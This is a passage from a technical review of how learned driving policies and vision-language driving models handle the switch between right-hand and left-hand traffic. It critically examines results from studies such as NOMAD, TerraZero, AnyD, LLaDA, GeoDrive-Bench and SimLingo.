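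A policy can also err by relying on the car's recent speed. In right-hand traffic, a car that has slowed for a right turn can often complete it without stopping, so the policy may have learned to continue. In left-hand traffic, a car given the same command at the same speed often has to wait.

### Mirrored recordings need mirrored commands

A right turn in left-hand traffic has the same shape as a left turn in right-hand traffic, seen in a mirror. Developers can therefore flip American images horizontally to imitate Australian roads. With a command in the training data, the flip has to change all three parts of each example:

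(o, c, a) → (F(o), s(c), −a)

Here F flips the image, s swaps "left" and "right", and −a is the driver's action with its sideways part reversed, so steering 20 degrees left becomes steering 20 degrees right. If the policy also receives a route point or its own turning rate, these change sign too. On a car with several cameras, the left and right views are swapped.

If a developer flips the images in a recording but forgets to change the command, a policy could learn the wrong meaning of "left" and "right". For example, a Boston recording might show a car turning left across oncoming traffic, with the command "turn left". In the flipped version, the car turns right across oncoming traffic, as it might in Singapore, but the command still reads "turn left". The policy could learn to reverse commands only in flipped images, because the lane markings and the position of oncoming cars show which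 images are flipped. It would then obey commands in Boston but do the opposite in Singapore. An open-loop test on more flipped recordings would not reveal the fault, because their commands would be wrong in the same way.

When a driving scene is mirrored, the codes for left and right are easy to swap, but commands written as sentences take more care. "Turn right here" becomes "turn left here", but "turn left right after the lights" should become "turn right right after the lights", because the original "right" means "immediately". "Take the second exit" stays the same because mirroring a roundabout doesn't change the order of its exits.

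Only some road signs still make sense after the flip. A sign that forbids left turns becomes one that forbids right turns, and the forbidden street is now on the right, so the sign still matches the scene. Words and numbers, however, are mirrored, so a model trained on such images gets no practice in reading "STOP" or a speed limit. If the command is to turn onto Main Street, the street sign no longer matches the name.

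### From American to Australian highways

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested PilotNet, a small network that predicts the steering angle from one front-camera image, on real roads. They trained it on American recordings released by NVIDIA, either unchanged or flipped, and tested each version on highways in Queensland, with and without further training on Australian images. The further training used 30,000 frames from about five hours of driving, chosen for varied steering so that long straight stretches would not dominate. They repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network.

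The table gives the mean squared steering error. The last column shows how much of PilotNet's attention was to the left of the lane, within it and to the right. To measure attention, the group estimated how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction.

| Training data | PilotNet error | ResNet error | Attention left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | 359.57 | 25% / 42% / 33% |
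| Flipped American | 930.03 | 824.27 | 75% / 21% / 4% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 | 41% / 48% / 10% |
| Flipped American, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 | 53% / 27% / 19% |

Flipping alone made the steering much worse, but flipping followed by Australian training gave the lowest error. This error was 16% lower than with ordinary American pretraining for PilotNet and 7% lower for ResNet, but the difference in degrees is tiny. The square roots of PilotNet's two lowest errors are 2.04 and 1.87 degrees, less than a fifth of a degree apart. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

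The huge errors in the first two rows are also less informative than they look, because steering hardly varies on a highway. For the third row, the paper gives a slope of 0.22 for the line relating predicted to actual angles. With a slope β, the squared error is at least (1 − β)² times the variance of the actual angles, so that variance is at most 4.17/0.78², or about 7. Always predicting the average steering angle would give a squared error equal to this variance, so the American model's error was at least about 50 times as large. Much of the improvement from 343.59 to 4.17 could come from learning the normal range of angles on these highways, which has little to do with the side of the road.

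Differences between the two cars may explain part of the original error. Mehraban and colleagues do not describe calibrating the cameras or steering sensors between the datasets. An off-centre or slightly rotated camera can make a car in the middle of its lane appear out of place. The group also resized the Australian images from a width-to-height ratio of 2.4 to 3, which stretches them sideways by about a quarter. If NVIDIA's images had different proportions, the same bend would have a different shape in the two datasets.

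Steering calibration is a less likely cause. A different steering ratio might turn an angle of two degrees into three, but probably not into 20. A wrong zero point would add a constant error, whereas the American model's predictions swung between 50 degrees one way and 40 degrees the other. A simple control would be to mirror the Australian test images, reverse their steering labels and run the original American model on them. The traffic would then appear on the familiar side, while most differences in camera and steering would remain.

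The error of 930 may also come from steering labels with the wrong sign. Flipping an image turns a left bend into a right bend, so the label's sign has to change too, and the paper does not say whether it did. Its table gives a correlation of −0.47 between the flipped PilotNet model's predictions and the actual steering angles, and −0.55 for ResNet. Labels with the wrong sign would produce negative correlations like these. Mehraban and colleagues instead blame mirrored road signs and other confusing features and call the predictions random, but random predictions should have a correlation near zero. The evidence is ambiguous because their text describes the same PilotNet figures as slopes. For predictions that range over 140 degrees, a slope of −0.47 would mean almost no relationship.

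The attention maps do not show which model adapted best. The flipped model steered worst, even though it focused most strongly on the left, where Mehraban and colleagues expect a model for left-hand traffic to focus. They suggest that it overcompensated, but attention to the left of the image could fall on the correct lane line or on a mirrored sign.

PilotNet receives no commands, and the test contains no junctions. Mehraban and colleagues chose highways to study lane keeping under controlled conditions. All cars on one carriageway of a divided highway travel in the same direction, so even a policy with a strong bias toward keeping right would rarely meet oncoming traffic.

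### Camera planners between Boston and Singapore

City streets are a harder test of switching driving sides. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) used nuScenes, which contains recordings from Boston and Singapore, to train camera-based planners in one city and test them in the other. The planners were small versions of VAD and SparseDrive. SparseDrive also receives the car's own motion as input.

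RoCA adds a module to such planners. The module stores typical driving situations and the path human drivers took in each. For a new scene, a statistical method called a Gaussian process measures how similar the scene is to the stored ones, combines their paths and estimates how uncertain the result is. The planner is then trained to match this prediction. This training requires no recorded path, so it can also use unlabelled images from the new city.

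These are the average errors in metres over three seconds:

| Training | VAD, Boston to Singapore | VAD, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city only | 1.245 | 1.157 | 0.904 | 1.014 |
| Fine-tuned on recordings from the second city | 1.193 | 1.105 | 0.544 | 0.671 |
| RoCA, first city only | 1.178 | 1.006 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
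| RoCA, with unlabelled images from the second city | 1.025 | 0.951 | 0.711 | 0.688 |
| RoCA, with recordings from the second city | 0.946 | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.511 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on Singapore data reduced SparseDrive's error by 40% and VAD's by only 4%. Both planners switched from right-hand to left-hand traffic and received the same kind of extra data, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the planner and does not measure how hard left-hand traffic is.

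The cities also differ in layout and appearance, and a change in appearance alone can considerably worsen performance. Yasarla and colleagues added artificial motion blur to the images for a SparseDrive model trained on both cities. Its error rose from 0.65 to 0.73 m and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.37%. By comparison, the models tested in an unfamiliar city had collision rates of 0.17% and 0.24%. With artificial darkness, the error was 0.58 m, which is lower than for normal images, although the paper describes a drop in performance.

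Averaging errors over all driving can also hide cases where the car ends up on the wrong side of the road. Turns are rare in nuScenes, and Yasarla and colleagues do not report cross-city errors on turns separately. The planners receive the usual turn code, which always matches the recorded drive.

### Mirroring a whole city map

The effect of driving side is easier to isolate when a policy receives a map instead of camera images, because lighting and unfamiliar signs cannot affect the result. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on recordings from nuPlan, a large collection of drives from three American cities and Singapore. The policy receives the car's speed, a goal position, nearby vehicles, and the surrounding lanes and road edges. It succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a nine-second scenario.

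The first policy learned to imitate human drivers from 3,200 Boston scenarios and reached 42% of its goals in Singapore. The group then adapted it with their method, NOMAD, which needs a map of the new city and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density, but no recorded drives. A program places cars on the map and gives each one a goal. The same policy controls all the cars and learns by trial and error, which is called self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or for leaving the road. A penalty for departing from the original policy's choices keeps the driving human-like. After a billion steps of interaction, the success rate in Singapore exceeded 90%.

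It is tempting to read the rise from 42% to over 90% as the cost of driving on the unfamiliar side. Wang and colleagues provide the comparisons that show otherwise, including a test in which they mirrored the map of the new city so that its traffic kept to the familiar side:

| Policy | Test scenarios | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Boston | Boston | 55.8% |
| Imitation, Boston | Singapore | 42.3% |
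| Imitation, Boston | Singapore, mirrored | 44.0% |
| Imitation, Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% |
| Imitation, Singapore | Boston | 36.7% |
| Imitation, Singapore | Boston, mirrored | 38.2% |
| Boston policy adapted with NOMAD | Singapore | 87.3% to 94.3% |

(The range in the last row covers different stages of the training.)

In Singapore, the Boston policy scored 13 points worse than a policy trained to imitate local drivers. In Boston, the Singapore policy scored 19 points worse than the local one. Mirroring the map recovered less than two points in each case, and with 800 test scenarios per city, gains that small could be due to chance. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences other than the side of the road, such as junction shape, lane width and traffic density.

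The table also shows that NOMAD improved the policy by much more than the change of city had worsened it. Even the local imitation policy reached only 55.5% of its goals, so most of the improvement comes from better driving in general. Self-play on Boston's map also improved the policy's driving in Singapore, but by much less, so the map of the new city clearly helps. NOMAD produced similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the same side of the road.

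A difference of only two points in the average success rate can still hide serious failures. In one scenario, the policy trained in Singapore controlled four cars in Boston and kept to the left. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. After adaptation with NOMAD, all four cars kept to the right through the same curve and reached their goals.

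The success rate may understate the problem for two reasons. A car that spends a few seconds on the wrong side still succeeds if it reaches its goal. The same policy also controls every moving car in the main test, so the cars share the same habits, which may prevent some of the collisions that human traffic would cause. Only 3.9% of the Boston policy's runs in Singapore involved a collision, while 36.0% involved leaving the road. For the Singapore policy in Boston, the figures were 11.2% and 26.9%.

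The policies also receive a goal position, which a passenger's command does not provide. In the right-turn example, a goal 20 m along the side street lies in the far lane in left-hand traffic and in the near lane in right-hand traffic, so it tells the policy where to finish, much as a route point does. The command "turn right" does not specify a lane, so the performance of a model that relies on it could drop more with the change of side than it did for these policies.

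### A policy that had only seen right-hand traffic

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a policy trained on one side of the road can drive on the other without any adaptation. TerraZero combines a fast traffic simulator from the company Applied Intuition with a method for training policies in it by self-play. The policies start from random weights and never imitate a human driver. To make them robust, the training varies how each car responds to the controls and how much collisions, comfort and other factors count toward the reward.

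The group trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each policy on all the other sets. Realism measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. In Singapore, a policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism, and one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. A policy trained on maps from Waymo, which also have only right-hand traffic, scored 0.753.

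Each of these figures rests on about 100 scenarios, so the differences between them mean nothing. A more important problem is that the realism score might not drop if a car kept to the wrong side. On a closely related score used by Wang and colleagues, the unadapted Boston policy reached 0.680 despite missing 58% of its goals in Singapore, and a policy that only held its speed reached 0.615. A realism score near 0.75 therefore suggests good driving but does not prove that the cars kept left.

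TerraZero's safety test is better evidence. The policy controls one car while all others repeat their recorded motion, so the rest of the traffic cannot start to drive the way the policy does. The score is the lowest of four marks, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision and driving in the permitted direction. A car that persistently drove against the traffic would therefore score badly even if its other three marks were high. The five policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore and 0.544 in Las Vegas, which supplied most of the American training maps from nuPlan. According to Wu and colleagues, the policy trained on American cities was as safe in Singapore as the others.

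The paper describes the result as left-hand driving that emerged without explicit supervision, but both the input and the reward guided the policy heavily. The input includes up to 200 nearby pieces of road and, for each lane, the direction of travel relative to the car. During training, the reward also fell whenever a car's heading differed from its lane's direction. A policy that learns to follow these directions needs no rule about left or right, because the map of Singapore supplies the correct directions.

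This does not explain why the policy learned to follow the lane directions rather than to keep right. On an ordinary two-way street with right-hand traffic, both rules lead to the same behavior. They differ on one-way streets and inside junctions, where keeping right is often not enough. Self-play gives the policy plenty of practice in these places, but Wu and colleagues instead credit the variation in car dynamics and rewards. They could test this by hiding the lane directions or removing the penalty for ignoring them, but they report neither test.

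NOMAD's results suggest that the reward may affect how well a policy transfers to roads where traffic drives on the other side. When Wang and colleagues trained their policy by self-play in Boston alone, it remained clearly worse in Singapore than one trained on the local map. Their reward had no term for lane direction. A lack of variety in the maps is a less likely explanation, since TerraZero's policies did about equally well after training on Las Vegas alone or on five artificial towns. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects also differ in many other ways, including the simulator and the amount of training.

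### Why cameras and imitation make the change harder

A camera-based policy has to infer the driving side from visual cues such as lane markings, oncoming cars and the direction in which parked cars face. A quiet street without markings may have almost no such cues, whereas a detailed map always records the driving side.

Imitation adds another difficulty because drivers recorded in Boston almost always keep right. "Stay on the right" therefore explains their behavior as well as "follow the direction of the lane" does, and the data contain few examples that would teach the policy which rule to use in Singapore. In self-play, cars lose points for their mistakes, so the policy also learns what happens in the wrong lane.

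No published comparison separates these two factors. NOMAD's starting policy has a map but learned by imitation, and it visibly tended to keep to the familiar side. TerraZero's policies combine a map with self-play and show no measurable loss. A camera policy trained by self-play on roads with right-hand traffic would provide the missing comparison, but TerraZero does not simulate cameras. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how a VLA would perform when it has to recognise the correct lane in an image.

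Large and varied training data may reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues cite the driving company Wayve as evidence that large models can drive in new cities without local recordings if those cities resemble the ones in the training data, but they add that places with distinctly different traffic still require them.

### Behavior near pedestrians in both cities

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how six driving models, including VLAs, behaved in Boston and Singapore, although the study was not designed to test turns. They took recorded images with a pedestrian near the car's path and either removed the pedestrian or made the scene look like night. They then measured how much each model's planned path changed. The models included SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5.

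The group wrote down seven predictions based on 88 images from Boston, then tested them on 148 images from Singapore, where four held. For example, models that planned to drive farther than a human in Boston tended to do so in Singapore, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 60% of the exact values stayed within the range estimated in Boston. A developer could therefore use results from one city to rank models for the other, but not to predict how far they will drive.

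This does not show that the models adapted to a new driving side. Several were already trained on Singapore roads, because their data came from nuPlan or nuScenes. SimLingo is an exception because it was trained in CARLA, but real images were also new to it.

The lighting test matters more for comparisons between cities. The artificial night moved every model's planned path at least twice as far, on average, as removing the pedestrian did. For camera-based models, much of a difference between Boston and Singapore may therefore come from how the images look.

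### Changing the command and the side together

None of these five studies tests whether a model follows a different command after the change of side:

| Study | Input | What tells the model where to go | Does the test change it in the same scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehraban and colleagues | One camera | Nothing | – |
| Yasarla and colleagues | Several cameras | Code for left, right or straight | No |
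| Wang and colleagues | Map and nearby vehicles | Goal position | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Map and nearby vehicles | Goal position, hidden in some training runs | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Cameras, in one case with a laser scanner | Differs between models | No |

A suitable test would combine the pairs of opposite commands from Language2Drive with the mirrored maps from NOMAD. The tester would choose a junction with exits on both sides and give the model "turn left" and "turn right", first in right-hand traffic and then in a mirrored version of the same junction. The result should include both the exit and the lane in which the car finishes, because different faults would then produce different patterns. For a model trained in right-hand traffic, the mirrored junction would show the following:

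| Model | Exit after "turn left" and "turn right" | Lane after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command | The same both times | Either |
| Follows the command but keeps to the familiar side | Correct both times | Wrong |
| Also trained on flipped images with unchanged commands | Wrong both times | Correct |
| Handles both sides | Correct both times | Correct |

The unmirrored junction is the control. A model that also fails there has a problem with commands or turns in general, not with left-hand traffic. For camera-based models, the simulator should mirror the road before adding the signs, so their text stays readable.

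## Giving a model the local traffic rules in words

Developers can tell a camera-based driving policy which city it is in or give it the local rules in writing, so it doesn't have to infer the driving side and the rules from the road. AnyD, a driving policy from 2023, receives a code for the city. LLaDA, from 2024, uses a language model to revise a plan after searching the local traffic handbook. GeoDrive-Bench, from 2026, tests whether models can answer questions about local rules, and its companion method, DriveOPD, trains them to answer without the handbook. Only AnyD's main results measure a path. LLaDA mainly produces a written plan and GeoDrive-Bench scores multiple-choice answers, so neither directly shows that a car would follow the rules.

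### One policy with a code for the city

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, gave AnyD one front-camera image, the car's speed, a command (left, forward or right) and the city code. The command selects an output branch, as in the branched network of 2017. The city code acts earlier, on the image features:

1. A vision network converts the image into a coarse grid with 512 channels, each of which responds to different visual patterns.
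2. AnyD looks up 512 learned numbers that represent the city.
3. An attention module with three heads combines these numbers with the image features. Each head produces one weight per channel and an overall weight for itself.
4. AnyD adds up the weighted heads and multiplies each channel by the result.
5. The branch for the command predicts five points of the path, covering the next 2.5 seconds.

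With F for the image features, w_h for the channel weights from head h and α_h for that head's overall weight, the features that reach the branches are

F_g = Σ α_h (w_h ⊗ F), summed over the three heads.

The same image can therefore lead to different paths in Boston and Singapore. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the code for an image, the module's attention moved from the middle and right of the image for Boston to the left for Singapore. They did not publish the two predicted paths, which would show whether the code also moves the car to the other side.

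The recordings come from 11 cities: Pittsburgh, Washington, Miami, Austin, Palo Alto, Detroit, Boston, Singapore, Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. Only Singapore has left-hand traffic. The table gives the average displacement error in metres. TCP and CILRS are older policies that receive no location.

| Policy | All 11 cities | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
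| TCP | 1.22 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| AnyD's planner without the city code | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| AnyD | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Shared policy, federated training | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| AnyD, federated training | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

AnyD's error was 9% lower on average than its own planner's without the code, but only 6% lower in Singapore, where two policies without any location did slightly better than AnyD. Singapore should have gained most if the code mainly helped the model choose which side of the road to drive on. The gain there was probably smaller because images from Singapore already show the driving side, so a shared policy trained there can infer it. Part of the average gain also comes from two training terms unrelated to location. Without them, AnyD's error was 1.09 m.

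The code also identifies the recording car, because each city comes from only one of three datasets with different cameras. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adjusting to the camera.

One of the added training terms makes the branch for the recorded command predict a path closer to the recorded one than the other branches do. On a road without an exit, this pushes the "left" and "right" branches away from the only path the car can take, whereas command augmentation teaches a policy to stay in its lane whatever the command. The term has a weight of only 0.001, and Zhu and colleagues did not test AnyD with impossible or counterfactual commands.

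They also did not train a separate policy for each city, so their results cannot show whether one policy with a city code beats 11 local ones. Federated training comes closest, but it still produces one shared policy. Each city trains on its own data for five steps, then a server averages the weights, and only the city's 512 numbers stay local. AnyD outperformed a shared policy most clearly in this setting, including in Singapore, where the error was 14% lower. *Dynamically Local-Enhancement Planner for Large-Scale Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a suitable comparison for two regions between a separate policy for each region, one policy trained on both, and a larger model that switches between local policies by location.

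For a closed-loop test, Zhu and colleagues changed one of three CARLA towns to left-hand traffic and made the traffic and pedestrians in another more aggressive. AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner without the code. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Zhu and colleagues give no separate score for the left-hand town. The older planner also has a different architecture, which accounted for about two fifths of AnyD's advantage over it on the real recordings.

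AnyD has no learned parameters for a new city, so it needs recordings from there. After further training that included drives from Guangzhou, AnyD's error was 0.84 m there, and its error in the original cities barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.04 m. The older planner reached 0.87 m in Guangzhou, but its error in the original cities rose from 1.24 to 1.33 m.

### Revising a plan with the local handbook

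A driver's handbook exists for almost every country, and a language model can read it without any driving data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, used GPT-4 for this in LLaDA, which needs no training of its own. One of their examples is a driver with a Californian licence who wants to make an unprotected right turn in Singapore:

1. The user supplies the plan, "Unprotected right", and any unexpected event, such as another driver honking. Here there is none. A person or a vision-language model can also describe the scene.
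2. A program writes a prompt that includes both places, California and Singapore. GPT-4 picks out one or two short traffic phrases from it, for example "right turn".
3. An ordinary text search collects every paragraph of the Singapore handbook that contains one of these phrases.
4. GPT-4 receives the paragraphs with the original request and writes a new plan of fewer than 20 words: "Yield to all other traffic and pedestrians before making your right turn."

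The advice is right, but it leaves out that the car has to enter the far lane of the side street. For a left turn in Singapore, LLaDA did give some advice on position, which was to keep left and not swing out to the right.

In the user study, 24 people each rated LLaDA's instructions in eight cases, with the relevant local law in front of them. The paper reports that 70.3% of participants thought the instructions strictly followed the law and 82.8% found them very or extremely helpful. These figures must be shares of the 192 ratings (135 and 159), because 70.3% of 24 is not a whole number of people. In at least 24 ratings, therefore, participants found an instruction very or extremely helpful but did not think it strictly followed the law. The participants, three quarters of whom were from the United States, compared the written instructions with the law but did not drive.

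Li and colleagues also checked LLaDA for dangerous advice in four situations: a stop sign, a red light, heavy rain and a crossing pedestrian. They found no errors in 50 examples of each. The rules for these situations are much the same everywhere, so the check shows little about whether LLaDA applies a local rule correctly.

The planning test used GPT-Driver, a language model that writes a path as a list of coordinates. The researchers trained it on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it on the Boston part. GPT-Driver first planned a path, LLaDA then wrote a guideline such as "In Boston, drive on the right side", and GPT-Driver planned again using the guideline.

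| | Average path error | Error after 3 s | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Driver | 0.63 m | 1.04 m | 0.58% |
| With LLaDA's guideline | 0.62 m | 1.02 m | 0.56% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the guidelines adapt GPT-Driver to Boston, but a one-centimetre improvement is weak support for this. Moving one path point in 350 by the width of a lane would produce it. By comparison, Yasarla and colleagues lowered the error of the camera planner SparseDrive by 34% by fine-tuning it on Boston recordings. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and GPT-Driver might have produced a slightly different path on a second attempt with the same prompt. Giving it the opposite guideline, "drive on the left side", would show whether the instruction affects the path at all.

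Like a driving command, LLaDA's output is a sentence that a planner has to follow, so the small effect is consistent with Qwen-Drive's weak response to commands given without a code. LLaDA is also too slow to run continuously in a moving car.

### Questions about six countries

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests an earlier step, whether a vision-language model can recognise the local rule from an image. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions use recorded scenes from China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and India. The prompt never names the country, so the model has to infer it from signs, number plates and road markings.

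The researchers began with 13 kinds of situation where rules or habits differ between countries, such as turning on a red light, roundabouts and bus lanes. They wrote a handbook for each country, then used an object detector and a large vision-language model to find matching scenes. The vision-language model generated questions whose wrong options would be correct in another country. The researchers then kept each scene but substituted another country's rules, to check that the answer depended on local rules. This step and basic quality checks cut about 17,000 questions to 5,800.

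Experts reviewed only a random tenth of the remaining questions, though Ma and colleagues call them human-validated. Claude checked the rest, using a prompt that the researchers had refined until Claude agreed with the experts 91% of the time.

The questions cover what is in the scene (perception), what other road users will do (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and rules that may not be visible in the image (region). The table averages the published scores of seven open models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The last two rows weight each country equally.

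| Country | Traffic keeps | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Right | 59% | 58% | 67% | 39% |
| United States | Right | 85% | 62% | 73% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | Left | 58% | 56% | 71% | 37% |
| Japan | Left | 22% | 42% | 81% | 31% |
| Singapore | Left | 65% | 62% | 75% | 29% |
| India | Left | 82% | 70% | 71% | 42% |
| Average, right-hand traffic | | 72% | 60% | 70% | 43% |
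| Average, left-hand traffic | | 57% | 58% | 75% | 35% |

Driving side does not explain these scores well. On planning questions, the models did slightly better in countries with left-hand traffic. They did much worse in those countries on perception questions, but mostly because of Japan. Without Japan, the left-hand average rises from 57% to 68%. Many Japanese questions concern road signs, and the models often failed to recognise Japan's triangular stop sign, a mistake a model can make whichever side it drives on.

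The region questions are harder, and on them the models did worse on average in countries with left-hand traffic. In one published example about school warning signs, InternVL3 chose the American design, a yellow diamond, for the United States, the United Kingdom, India and China, even though it had correctly identified each country.

### How much the rule helps

Ma and colleagues also gave the models the relevant rule, and they repeated the test without the image. The table shows overall accuracy:

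| Model | Neither | Image only | Rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.5% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 48.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 47.2% | 58.8% | 64.6% | 77.7% |

All three models scored higher with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. Even with neither, they got nearly half the answers right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers suggest that choosing a cautious action, such as slowing down or yielding, is often enough to answer correctly. A good score is therefore only partial evidence that a model has understood the scene.

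The gain from a rule also depends on finding the right one. When the researchers gave InternVL3 an unrelated rule from the same country instead of the relevant one, its accuracy on planning questions fell from 81% to 65%. With the country's entire handbook, InternVL3 scored 83%, but Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 83% to 51%. Some models therefore need a search like LLaDA's. The test did not include the more dangerous mistake of giving a model the rule for the wrong country, such as "keep right" in London.

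### Training a model to answer without the rule

DriveOPD is meant to make the handbook unnecessary once training is over. It uses two copies of the same vision-language model. One copy, the teacher, receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, with every country name replaced by "this country". The other, the student, receives only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and at each word the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next words. Training changes only the student, to reduce

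KL(π_T(· | x, q, H) ‖ π_S(· | x, q)),

where x is the image, q the question and H the handbook, and π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match.

Suppose an image shows a Japanese stop sign, and the teacher gives the answer "stop" a probability of 90% while the student gives it 20%. Training raises the student's probability towards 90%. Because the student never receives the handbook, it has to link the answer to something in the image or the question.

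DriveOPD raised InternVL3's accuracy from 61.0% to 77.3% without the rule, about the same as the original model's accuracy with it. On Japanese perception questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 94%. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 57.9% to 75.7% overall.

These scores do not show that the models can apply the rules to new scenes, because the researchers tested them on the same 5,053 questions used for training. Ma and colleagues point out that training never used the answer key, but a teacher with the handbook often chooses the correct answer, so its probabilities work as an imperfect answer key. The student may have learned that an inverted triangle with Japanese text means "stop", which would be useful on the road, or it may have memorised answers to particular questions. A test on scenes left out of training would help to show which.

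### From a correct answer to a correct path

The three approaches differ in what they measure and in what they would need to work in a new country:

| Approach | Source of local information | What the results measure | Needed for a new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyD | City code | Predicted path; driving in CARLA | Recorded drives |
| LLaDA | Handbook and place name | Written plan; path error in Boston | Handbook |
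| DriveOPD | Image, after training with handbooks | Multiple-choice answer | Handbook, images and further training |

A model that answers GeoDrive-Bench questions correctly may still drive incorrectly, because the benchmark does not test whether the model applies a rule when nobody asks about it or whether the rule changes the planned path. Each question points to the relevant issue and offers four answers, but a driving model has to identify the issue without a prompt and produce exact positions. A model could correctly choose "keep left" for Singapore and still plan the tight right turn it learned in Boston, especially since some models plan paths that don't match their written reasoning.

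Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure low-level planning, and they intend to add closed-loop tests. A simpler step would be to ask a driving VLA about a traffic rule at a junction, have it plan a path through the same junction, and count how often the path breaks the rule after a correct answer. If that happened often, more training on questions would do little to improve the driving.

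Displacement error measures how close a predicted path is to the recorded one, but it doesn't show which rule the car followed. AnyD could predict a close path and still creep over the stop line at a red light. Properly testing whether a model follows local rules requires checking its path against those rules, for example by recording which lane the car enters and whether it waits.

### What a handbook leaves out

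One objection to written rules is that they contain too little geometry. "Drive on the left" does not specify where a lane runs through a wide junction. For an emergency vehicle on a German motorway, LLaDA's plan was to "Move to the right", which Li and colleagues present as an example of the German rescue lane. But drivers in the leftmost lane must move left and everyone else must move right, which opens a corridor between them. The plan did not state which lane the car was in, so the instruction could send it into the path of the emergency vehicle.

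Handbooks also omit much of what local drivers do. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left often goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. An oncoming car given only the official rule may start at the same moment. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, separate general driving skill from local habits, such as how readily drivers yield and how small a gap they accept when merging. Words can describe these habits only roughly. According to the Indian handbook in GeoDrive-Bench, drivers often fail to yield at roundabouts, but a planner needs a specific gap size to wait for.

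Deng and colleagues instead summarise recorded traffic in each area as a short list of numbers, which they store in the map and give to one shared policy. They report safer and more comfortable driving than their baselines in CARLA. They criticise approaches such as AnyD for needing separate parameters for each region, though AnyD adds only 512 per city to a network of about 24 million. Both methods depend on local recordings.

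Written rules are useful because they are easy to obtain and cover events that recordings rarely contain. If a driver meets an ambulance once in 100 hours, five hours of local recordings have only about a 5% chance of including one, but the driver's handbook includes the relevant rule. A new law can also take effect long before a fleet has recorded how drivers respond to it.

This argument is strongest for exceptions, such as one city's ban on turning right on red, and weakest for which side of the road to drive on. Every ordinary drive in Singapore shows that traffic keeps left, and TerraZero's policies drove there with a lane map and no written rule. For a car without such a map, a sentence saying which side to drive on could still help where the street gives no clues, if the planner responds to it.

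## Making the command weigh more in the model's decision

A planner that barely responds to "turn left" is unlikely to respond to a traffic rule stated in words. Developers have tried to strengthen the response by training on alternative instructions for the same scene, by amplifying the command's effect while the car drives, and by having one model choose a manoeuvre for another to carry out. A stronger response helps when the command is clear and feasible, but most of these methods have no step for detecting when it isn't.

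### Alternative paths for one scene

Training does little to make a model use an instruction that only describes the recorded drive. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its model on several instructions for the same image, each with its own path. This method is called Action Dreaming because no car has to drive these paths. A program starts from the saved state of a CARLA scene, moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths for about 2.5 seconds, and calculates where the car would go under different controls. It also checks for collisions, so the data can safely include instructions such as "Ram into the construction cone."

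The last column below gives success rates for a comparison model that learned only CARLA's usual navigation commands.

| Instruction | How the program creates the path | What counts as success | Without Action Dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go faster | Recorded steering, more than half throttle | Predicted speed rises clearly | 56.5% |
| Slow down | Recorded steering, brakes on | Predicted speed falls clearly | 22.6% |
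| Reach a given speed | Random target from 0 to 126 km/h | Final speed within 20% of the target, or of what the car could reach | 19.4% |
| Change lane | Path shifted to another lane or the pavement | Path ends nearer the new endpoint than the recorded one | 3.2% |
| Drive to an object | Path and speed changed to reach it | Path closer to the new one, or the right speed if the two paths are alike | 21.0% |

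SimLingo averaged 73.0% over the five types. The comparison model averaged 24.5% in the paper's table but 28.2% in its text. Lane changes are the most informative type, because a model that repeats the recorded path always fails them. SimLingo succeeded on 83% of these and the comparison model on 3.2%, which is good evidence that the training made the path depend on the words. Success on "go faster" is weaker evidence, because a model that ignores the instruction still passes whenever the recorded driver was about to accelerate.

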